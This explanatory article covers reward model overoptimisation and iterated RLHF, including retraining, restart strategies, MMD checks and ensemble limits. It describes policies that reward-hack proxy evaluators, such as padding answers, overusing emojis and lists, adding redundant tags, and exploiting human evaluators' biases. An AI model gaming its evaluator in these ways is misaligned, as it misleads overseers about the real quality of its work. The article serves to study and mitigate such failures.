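# Co-evolving evaluators: retraining, replacing and rechecking a proxy as the search moves

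## What happens to a fixed evaluator when the search moves

Much of machine learning works by search. A process produces candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the process shifts towards whatever scored well. Search in this sense includes evolution, reinforcement learning (in which a model adjusts itself to earn more reward) and sampling many answers to keep the best. The evaluator can be a trained model, a set of tests, a written list of criteria or a person. The real goal, such as a helpful answer or a program without bugs, is usually too slow or expensive to measure thousands of times, so the evaluator measures a proxy, a quantity that has so far correlated with that goal.

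A search changes what it produces as it runs, so people end up using an evaluator on different outputs from the ones they checked it on. To deal with this, engineers can co-evolve the evaluator, which means retraining, replacing or rechecking it while the search is still running.

Suppose an employer screens job applications by counting words from the advertisement. At first the filter works fairly well, because people who have done the job tend to describe it in those words. Then applicants hear about the filter and paste the advertisement into their CVs, and a few months later the highest scores go to those who copied the most. The filter is the same, but the search distribution has changed, meaning the range of outputs that the search currently produces and how often each kind occurs (here, the CVs that arrive in a given month).

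*R²PO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, gives a small machine-learning example. During training, a rule rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning and its answer with tags, but checked only that the tags were present. The final evaluation script was stricter and accepted each tag only once. At training step 100, when the model had mastered the format, the difference hardly mattered. By steps 2,000 to 3,000, the model was adding redundant reasoning blocks, which the training rule did not penalize but the final script rejected.

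### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The most studied evaluator of this kind is the reward model, the scoring component in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe. It begins with a language model that engineers have already tuned on example answers. This model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and many thousands of such choices make up the training data. To turn choices into scores, the recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that a person prefers answer $a_1$ to answer $a_0$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

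$$P(a_1 \succ a_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a_1) - R(a_0))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$ over all the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, now called the policy, to write answers with a high reward.

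The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The comparisons also come from the starting model, so they hold little direct information about answers that model would almost never write. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons from the starting model, the reward model that best fits those answers is in general not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. A reward model can rarely match human judgement everywhere, so fitting gives up accuracy where data are sparse to gain it where data are plentiful. In a toy task, they measured how accurately a deliberately tiny reward model ranked pairs of answers from the current policy. Its accuracy fell quickly once the policy moved, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

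### Distance and overoptimisation

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) from a reference policy, most often the starting one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence of the current policy $\pi$ from the reference $\pi_0$, we draw outputs from $\pi$ and average the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Keeping the best of $n$ samples moves the distribution by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 3.6 for a hundred samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate.

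Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens along this distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-$n$ selection and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning.

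Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy earns a higher proxy reward even on new prompts.

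Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, the longer answer may always be better among the original answers, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the search keeps adding length after it stops helping. Noise alone would not explain the decline. If a score were true worth plus well-behaved random error, high scores would exaggerate worth, but a higher score would still mean higher worth on average.

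No single value of KL divergence marks the point where a fixed evaluator becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for a comparable amount of optimisation. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

Could one avoid the whole problem by collecting far more comparisons before the search starts? Apparently the returns are meagre. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the highest true gain that any amount of selection could reach. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons,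 $\sqrt{\log M}$, a quantity that goes from about 2.5 to 3.6 over their whole 500-fold range. (For the smallest reward models a plain $\log M$ fits about as well. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits badly.)

Their theory gives a similar result for distance. The KL divergence worth allowing grows like $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. These results assume that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers were good. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when labelling follows the search, as updated evaluators require.

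### An example with a thousand outputs

In a hypothetical example, a search produces 1,000 outputs. The evaluator scores 990 of them correctly; these average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none is above 0.8. The other ten exploit an error in the evaluator, so each scores 0.95 but is worth only 0.2. A check on the whole sample would find the evaluator right 99% of the time. But if the search keeps the top 1% by score, all ten outputs it keeps are exploits worth 0.2, while ten chosen at random would average about 0.5. Selection alone has moved the distribution by 4.6 nats, well within the range that Gao and colleagues explored.

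Suppose somebody labels those ten at their true worth and retrains the evaluator, and this fully corrects the error. The search runs again, and five of the next 1,000 outputs exploit a different error, scoring 0.9 but worth only 0.3. The top 1% now contains these five and five sound outputs worth 0.8. A search that learns from the outputs it keeps will make more of both. If nobody relabels anything and the third batch contains fifty of the new exploits, the top 1% will again be all exploits.

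| Batch | Evaluator right on whole batch | Mean score of top 1% | Mean true worth of top 1% | Evaluator right on top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, original evaluator | 99% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Second, after one repair | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Third, no further repair | 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0% |

The search finds the evaluator's errors just by selecting for high scores. Sound outputs score at most 0.8, so any higher score is a mistake by the evaluator. Fixing one mistake shifts selection to outputs that benefit from another.

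How soon an error does damage depends on the kind of search. Selection picks out a rare exploit as soon as it appears in the sample. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward than average, and it weights each output's influence by its current probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the course of training. But for the guarantee to hold over longer training, those outputs must be exponentially rarer at the start. This is consistent with the late appearance of the redundant tags in *R²PO*.

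Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help, because a wrongly low score for a mediocre output can stop the policy from settling on it. A raw count of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. When they weighted mistakes by the harm each could do, the resulting measure usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ranking accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the reward model puts the better answer first), though its correlation with that quality was sometimes still weak.

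### The update loop, and what keeping pace means

Schemes that update the evaluator share a cycle. The search generates a batch of outputs, and people or a test they trust label some of them. Engineers then revalidate the evaluator by comparing its scores with those labels, which checks it against what the search produces now. If the scores have gone wrong, they update the evaluator, and the search resumes against the new version. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) highlights the resulting feedback in RLHF, where the current policy generates the data used to train the next reward model. The search and the evaluator shape each other, and the cycle doesn't rule out an arms race in which both keep changing without getting closer to the real goal.

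Engineers can retrain the evaluator or replace it with a different judge, a new list of criteria or a harder test set. They can also keep a person in the loop to continue selecting and labelling outputs and fixing the tests. People can be exploited too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF produced an illusion of better performance by exploiting human evaluators' biases.

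Retraining does not always require new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones and gave more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that their gold model rated above a reference from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is less clear that the weighting caused the gain. In a separate single-run comparison, keeping the old reward model and only measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy raised the figure from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. They had also flattened the weights so heavily that a ratio of a million to one would shrink to about 1.01 to one.

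An evaluator keeps pace with a search if its error on the search's current outputs does not grow from round to round, so that $e_{t+1} \le e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error in round $t$. The error is measured against an anchor, which is a set of labels or tests from outside the loop that the search does not optimise. Where the search selects, its current outputs are the ones it returns. In the table, the error on these outputs goes from 100% to 50% and back to 100%, so the evaluator kept pace across the repair but not afterwards. Checks on the whole batch would have shown errors of 1%, 0.5% and 5%, which look small. The definition concerns only the trend, so an evaluator that is wrong about a third of the outputs in every round keeps pace but is still poor.

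Progress reports on these schemes can include any of three easily confused numbers. The score under the current evaluator is the easiest to obtain and the least informative, especially across an update. In the example, it fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while true worth rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Scores from two Bradley-Terry reward models don't even have a common zero point.

The score under a fixed outside measure shows whether the search is making progress, provided that the measure is independent of the evaluator being optimized. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After around 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Such a divergence is a useful warning, but reward models trained on halves of the same data may well share blind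 spots, and the comparison would miss an exploit that raises both scores.

The definition refers to the evaluator's accuracy on current outputs, which can change independently of the other two quantities. A policy may keep improving for some time while its evaluator decays, and a search can be stuck even when its evaluator is accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for outputs that combine an unusually high reward with weak independent support. This takes little effort and is a way to look for decay before it shows in the results.

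Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, recorded all three in one experiment. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a judge model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They tuned the judge's probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze the judge. They also checked every training output against an answer key, which did not affect the reward. Over 25,600 outputs, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed rate of correct answers by 0.074 on average, about half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and actual correctness stayed stable. The language model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, level with training on the answer key itself.

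A fixed evaluator can stay accurate when the search does not go far. This search ran for 100 steps, and the judge was the company's own product. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the same frozen judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but 17% were correct.

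## Retraining the reward model on fresh labels: iterated RLHF

When a search moves beyond the outputs its reward model was trained on, researchers can collect human labels for the new outputs and retrain the reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats this process. The first round is ordinary RLHF, and each later round starts by labelling the previous round's outputs.

### One round, and the loop

At the start of each round, engineers use the latest policy to generate two answers to each prompt in a set. People mark the better answer in each pair. Before training on these labels, the engineers can run the existing reward model on the same pairs and count how often it ranks the worse answer higher. This measures its error on the search's current outputs. Revalidating takes the least extra work at this point in the cycle because no model has trained on the new labels yet. The engineers then train a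 new reward model on the new pairs, usually together with older ones. They run reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for KL divergence, and the resulting policy is used to generate the answers for the next round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, wrote this loop as an algorithm with three open choices. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

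```
policy[0] = supervised model
for k = 1 to K:
    for each prompt x in the labelling set:
        draw answers y0, y1 from policy[k-1]
        ask the labeller which answer is better
    new_pairs[k] = all the labelled pairs from this round

    data    = COMBINE_DATA(new_pairs[1..k])        # choice 1
    rm[k]   = train a fresh reward model on data
    reward  = COMBINE_REWARDS(rm[1..k])            # choice 2
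    start   = CHOOSE_START(policy[0..k-1])         # choice 3
    policy[k] = reinforcement learning from start, using reward
return policy[K]
```

The choices settle how much a round inherits from the rounds before it.

| Choice | Options that Wolf and colleagues compared |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a sample from every round, with the total size held constant; everything collected so far |
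| Reward | Newest reward model; mean score of all reward models so far; lowest of their scores; a single model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The supervised model; a point between the last round's start and its end; the last round's policy |

Using the lowest score can be misleading because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero. A reward model whose scores all run a few points lower than the others' could supply the minimum in every case. The mean doesn't have this problem, because shifting one model's scores by a constant shifts every average by the same amount.

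The intermediate starting policy is a weighted average of network weights, $(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}$, where $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ are the weights at the beginning and end of the last round. With $\eta = 1$, the next round starts from the last policy, and a smaller value undoes part of the last round's change in weights.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines iterated RLHF so that each round keeps all the old data and adds the new pairs, $\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \mathcal{D}_t \cup \{\text{new pairs}\}$. The new pairs come from the policy's own random sampling, which wastes some of the labelling effort. Deliberately choosing which outputs to label is a separate technique.

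### From Atari games to monthly retraining

The need for fresh labels appeared before anyone applied the method to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short video clips, and kept collecting comparisons while the agents learned. When they instead trained the reward predictor offline, on comparisons gathered only at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies were very long.

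Ziegler and colleagues moved to language models in 2019 and compared offline labels with online labels, which are collected during training. They needed online labels to get their best summaries. But coordinating human labelling with a training run was awkward, and they came to favour alternating between large batches of labelling and training, as iterated RLHF does today.

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. According to Wolf and colleagues, the purpose was to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions and collected human labels in weekly batches.

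It is harder to find out how often laboratories do this now. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which reward models and preference data keep changing, but gives no interval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It lists four reward models with data up to 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, which are gaps of 25, 31 and 41 days. This is one product, trained to make people chat more, and other teams may well keep a different schedule.

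Each of the four reward models was trained on all the comparisons available by its date, and Nie and colleagues tested each one on all four batches. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked the same way as the annotators. It covers conversations that annotators read but did not take part in.

| Reward model's data end in | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
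|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model that was about 72% accurate on its latest batch was only 56% to 62% accurate on the next one, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining brought accuracy back to between 72% and 74%. When the annotators chatted with the character themselves, accuracy was lower, at 50% to 55% on the next batch and 63% to 67% after retraining.

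So the error just after retraining stayed roughly level for three months, and in that sense the evaluator kept up with the search. But not all of the drift came from the search, because the product was changing too (it gained image generation during these months). Nie and colleagues also don't say, for this test, whether the pairs in a batch were separate from the ones used in training, although they kept the two apart elsewhere. If the two overlapped, the accuracy measured just after retraining is overstated. Overlap can't explain the low scores on later batches, since those pairs did not exist when the reward model was trained.

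Annotators disagree about what is engaging, which also limits how high these numbers can go. In another test, a trained reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator's label 60% of the time, and 71% of the time when all three annotators had given the same label.

### Four rounds against a gold model

Nie and colleagues followed one version of the loop. Comparing versions requires running the whole loop many times, which is practical only with small models and simulated labels. Wolf and colleagues did this with the gold-model method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for a single round.

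Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer. They trained a new reward model on the chosen data for five passes, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, evaluating it every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration that had four seeds. Even at this size, one seed of one configuration took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus another 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

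The KL penalty did little to keep the policies near their starting point. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats away lost only 0.02 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.02 points moves a preference from 50% to 50.5%. Best-of-$n$ selection would need around $10^{87}$ samples to reach 200 nats.

After a single round of RLHF, the gold score followed the familiar curve, rising at first and then deteriorating badly beyond about 200 nats, where it fell below zero. The zero point is arbitrary, so the score matters only in comparison with other runs. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at those distances, however Wolf and colleagues had combined the data. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the gain came by the third round, and every configuration still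 showed slight overoptimisation after the fourth.

Keeping all the data worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. A constant-sized sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest pairs. This order was already visible in the second round. Making sure the sample covered every prompt exactly once made little difference.

Combining old and new reward models mostly gave disappointing results. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using only the newest one. The larger reward models did better in every configuration, and using their mean or lowest score as the reward came close to the results from keeping all the data. A team that can't store or retrain on old comparisons might therefore get much of the benefit by keeping the old reward models, though it would have to run all of them on every output during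 training.

Fresh labels seem to help in their own right, as well as by enlarging the dataset. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on everything had 4,000 comparisons to learn from, against 1,000 in the first, and Wolf and colleagues connect its advantage to the larger dataset. The reward model trained on only the newest pairs gives a cleaner comparison, because it had 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first-round model, and the policy trained with it still avoided the collapse.

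A useful control would have been a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons, all from the starting policy. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias fitted applied here, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 10%. But they fitted the rule to best-of-$n$ selection with other models, so the 10% figure is a rough guess.

The other limits come from the simulation. The gold model is also a trained model, so an exploit that both it and the proxy score too highly would count as progress. It is also much more consistent than human labellers, who contradict one another and get tired. Wolf and colleagues defend their use of a small policy by citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that finding covered only a single round. A more capable policy might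 find exploits that a 410-million-parameter model can't produce, which could lead to different kinds of errors in later rounds. Retraining also restored the accuracy of the Meta reward models, which had 70 billion parameters and used real annotators, and this slightly eases the concern about size.

Four rounds can't establish a long-run trend either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes a toy experiment in which a policy picked points in a ten-dimensional space, a small neural network predicted how good each point was, and the network was retrained on the policy's choices 4,000 times. The policy first moved towards the true optimum and then drifted away from it, so early gains don't rule out a later decline. The 4,000 rounds can't be converted into weeks of RLHF training, because each one is tiny compared with a round of RLHF.

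### Accuracy also wears out within a round

Proxy and gold scores can be close on average but differ for the highest-scoring outputs, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full score distributions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

To compute it, one takes the policy's current answers and scores them all twice, with the proxy and with the gold model. Each list of scores is then rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, because two reward models that differ only in their zero point and unit would rank all policies identically. With $r$ and $r'$ drawn from the proxy's scores and $g$ and $g'$ from the gold scores,

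$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, g)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity between two scores. It is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The first two terms give the typical similarity within each list, and the last gives the similarity across the lists. If both lists come from the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

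Suppose nine out of ten answers exploit the proxy. The proxy scores those nine high and the other one low, and the gold model does the reverse. After rescaling, the proxy gives each of the nine $+\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the other $-3$, while the gold model gives each of the nine $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the other $+3$. The two sets of scores have the same mean and variance, but their distributions are mirror images, and the MMD detects this difference.

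With all the data kept and the policy restarted each round, the MMD fell at first. This makes sense, since a policy restarted from the supervised model needs some training before its answers resemble the ones people labelled. As training continued past that point, the MMD rose again in every round, most steeply in the first.

The retrained reward model is most accurate near the outputs it learned from, and it starts to lose accuracy as soon as the search moves past them. Whether it seems to keep pace therefore depends on when it is checked. A check on the newly labelled pairs right after retraining gives the most favourable result, but users will get the outputs from the end of the round, which are also the ones labelled for the next round. Retraining more often would shorten the period when the model is out of date. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama point out that retraining after every policy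 update would take too many resources to be practical, so their method retrains in a few stages.

The MMD can also mislead, because it compares the distributions of scores and ignores which answer got which score. If the proxy scores three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the gold model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the two rank the answers in opposite orders, but their score distributions are identical. So although a high MMD reliably indicates a problem, a low one is only weak evidence that the proxy agrees with the gold model. In the fourth round, for example, using only the newest pairs gave a consistently low MMD, but keeping all the data produced better answers.

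Nie and colleagues saw the same decline in the reward model's reliability within a round in a live product. On user traffic, the reward model scored their twelfth generation's answers above those of the previous generation 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%. When they tested the twelfth generation on real users, the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Regular retraining had not prevented this, because a single round of reinforcement learning was enough to move the model beyond the range where the reward model was reliable.

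They responded by taking shorter steps, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three generations did better with users. The rule follows from the rise in MMD. If the reward model is reliable only near its latest data, a policy that beats its predecessor by a wide margin has probably moved away from that data, so a very high score is a reason to distrust the policy.

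### What old comparisons protect against

If the first reward model overrates long answers, the first policy learns to pad its answers. People label the padded answers as worse, the second reward model learns this, and the second policy stops padding. The third batch of comparisons comes from the second policy, so it contains hardly any padded answers. A third reward model trained on this batch alone gets almost no evidence that padding is bad. Because it starts from the same untrained checkpoint as the first, it can easily overrate long answers again, and the policy can go back to padding. This cycle could repeat indefinitely. If the engineers keep the old comparisons, the training data still includes the evidence against padding.

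This matters even more when the policy restarts from the supervised model, because the restarted policy produces ordinary answers before it produces optimised ones. A reward model trained only on optimised answers has few examples of the ordinary kind, but the full set of comparisons covers both.

Policies can forget for the same reason. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming verse. Meta then trained on top answers from all the earlier versions.

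Meta's table of later reward models shows no sign of forgetting. The December model, trained on all the labels, scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly better than the September model's 72.5%. Nie and colleagues credit the consistent instructions they gave annotators. If the instructions had changed halfway, old and new labels would have contradicted each other, and keeping all of them would have been less attractive. They did not train a reward model on the newest batch alone, so nobody knows how much such a model would have forgotten.

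If each reward model is trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and every round adds the same number, the $k$-th model takes $k$ times as much compute to train as the first. The total over $K$ rounds is $K(K+1)/2$ units, where one unit is the compute for the first model. For the four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, that is 10 units, compared with 4 for training on only the newest data. Weekly updates for a year would take 1,378 units, compared with 52. The newest comparisons also become a small share of the data (a tenth by round ten), even though they are the only ones about current outputs.

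A reward model too small to represent people's preferences everywhere can't take advantage of a complete record. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, drift away from the optimum was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true goal, and a larger reward model could improve the standard loop substantially. The reward model in that toy experiment also trained on only the latest 50 outputs and received five new ones per round, so each output dropped out after ten rounds.

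The same work traces the problem to a missing term in the policy's training, because the usual algorithms ignore the policy's influence on the next reward model. Working out that influence gives a correction for each output $y$. In the simplest case, where the reward model $r$ learns a true value $U$ directly, it is proportional to

$$-\,(r(y) - U(y))\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The correction is negative where the reward model overrates an output, and it is larger where training on that output would change the score more. A policy trained with it avoids exploits that the next update would remove anyway. With a language model of one billion parameters, a practical version that estimates the error from two successive reward models beat the standard loop in 242 comparisons and lost in 201, with 374 ties. That is a modest advantage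 for the correction, and it doesn't show that the standard loop made the language model worse.

Fresh data appear to be better for the prompts used in reinforcement learning, as opposed to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

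### Where the policy restarts

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from the supervised model after each round. Policies that continued from the last round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted with the same data strategy improved every round. Starting from a point between the supervised model and the last policy gave steady gains on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

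A policy that exploits the old reward model is hard to correct with a better one, because long optimisation reduces the variety of the policy's answers. If nearly every sample contains the same exploit, even an accurate reward model has few answers without it to reinforce. The labels also become less informative, because people comparing two answers that share the exploit choose between them for some other reason, and their choice contains no evidence about the exploit.

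A restart removes the policy's bad habits, but it also limits how far the search can go. Every policy gets one round of training from the same starting point, which in this experiment meant 6,000 steps. Earlier rounds influence it only through the reward model, which can rank the policy's answers but can't supply new ones. If an excellent kind of answer takes 15,000 steps of gradual change to reach, repeating 6,000-step rounds won't reach it. A more typical KL penalty would tighten the limit, since it pulls every policy back towards the same supervised model. When training continues from the last policy, the penalty usually refers to the new starting point, so the policy can move further from the original model over the rounds, which extends the search but also lets bad habits build up.

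Wolf and colleagues suspect that starting from the point in between could catch up with full restarts with more rounds and larger reward models. In their runs, the larger reward model helped it a lot, but four rounds were too few to show whether it would catch up.

Nie and colleagues describe another compromise, which Meta uses to train its chat characters. The process begins with supervised training on the original 70-billion-parameter checkpoint, so the weights start afresh. But the training examples include the highest-scoring answers from recent models to recent user prompts, which lets progress carry over. Exploits can carry over too, because the reward model selected those answers. To catch them, the team tracks features such as length, formatting and the number of emojis, and looks for any that are more common among the selected answers than the rejected ones. This isn't always enough.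 When the team removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, the policy's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 steps, apparently because it was imitating earlier turns of the conversation, which retraining the reward model would not have fixed.

### When the labels reward the exploit

Keeping all the data and restarting the policy is the best-supported recipe, but it struggled in one experiment. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a starting model whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant bias, such as overusing a particular word. When two answers were otherwise similar, the labeller, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But the model's biased answers were more helpful overall, so they won most of their comparisons. A comparison records only which answer won, so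 the reward model learned to favour the bias along with the quality.

Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterated RLHF. In the second and third rounds, the bias spread as quickly as in the first, until nearly every answer had it. It spread more slowly in the fourth round, and the fifth largely suppressed it.

Even then, the labels did not show that the bias was a problem. By that point, the policy that supplied the new comparisons showed the bias in almost all of its answers. Because both answers in a typical new pair were biased, the new pairs no longer favoured the bias, and they gradually diluted the old pairs that did. The first round had 5,120 prompts and each later round added 2,560, so the original comparisons still made up a third of the data in the fifth round. Keeping old comparisons preserves earlier mistakes as well as earlier corrections. Hahm and colleagues did not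 test whether dropping the old pairs would have removed the bias sooner.

The fifth round also improved the answers less than the earlier rounds had, because bias and quality were correlated in this model's outputs. Replacing the reward model with any of four independent ones didn't solve this. Each preferred unbiased answers, other things being equal, but still selected for the bias when choosing among this model's outputs. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces a model with this correlation.

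## Checking whether the evaluator is still valid, and choosing what to relabel

Labels cost money, so engineers want to know when an evaluator has gone out of date and which outputs to label when it has.

The most direct check is to label a random sample of the search's current outputs and count the evaluator's mistakes. This estimates the error used in the definition of keeping pace. The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise. If the evaluator is wrong about 10% of outputs, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of 3 points, so a rise to 13% could easily go unnoticed. The sample can also miss rare exploits. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Labelling also takes time, and the search will have moved on by the time the results arrive unless it waits for them.

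Two other signals, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data, need no new labels.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of evaluators trained for the same job with some random differences. Their scores should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ more on unfamiliar outputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether disagreement among reward models rises as the search moves. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally good on ordinary validation data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But as a policy trained against one of the reward models, their rankings of its outputs diverged more and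 more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

The ensemble did not reveal errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of five, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members rated these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with a panel of judge models, whose reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell.

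Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can fix this. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives an answer the score $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. If these errors are independent, then for $J$ judges

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

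Averaging over more judges doesn't remove the shared error $c$, and $c$ doesn't affect how much the judges disagree. An answer worth 3 that every judge overrates by 4 gets the same scores as an answer worth 7 that they rate correctly.

When judges' errors are correlated, adding more judges helps less than adding independent ones would. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then $J$ judges are equivalent to $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

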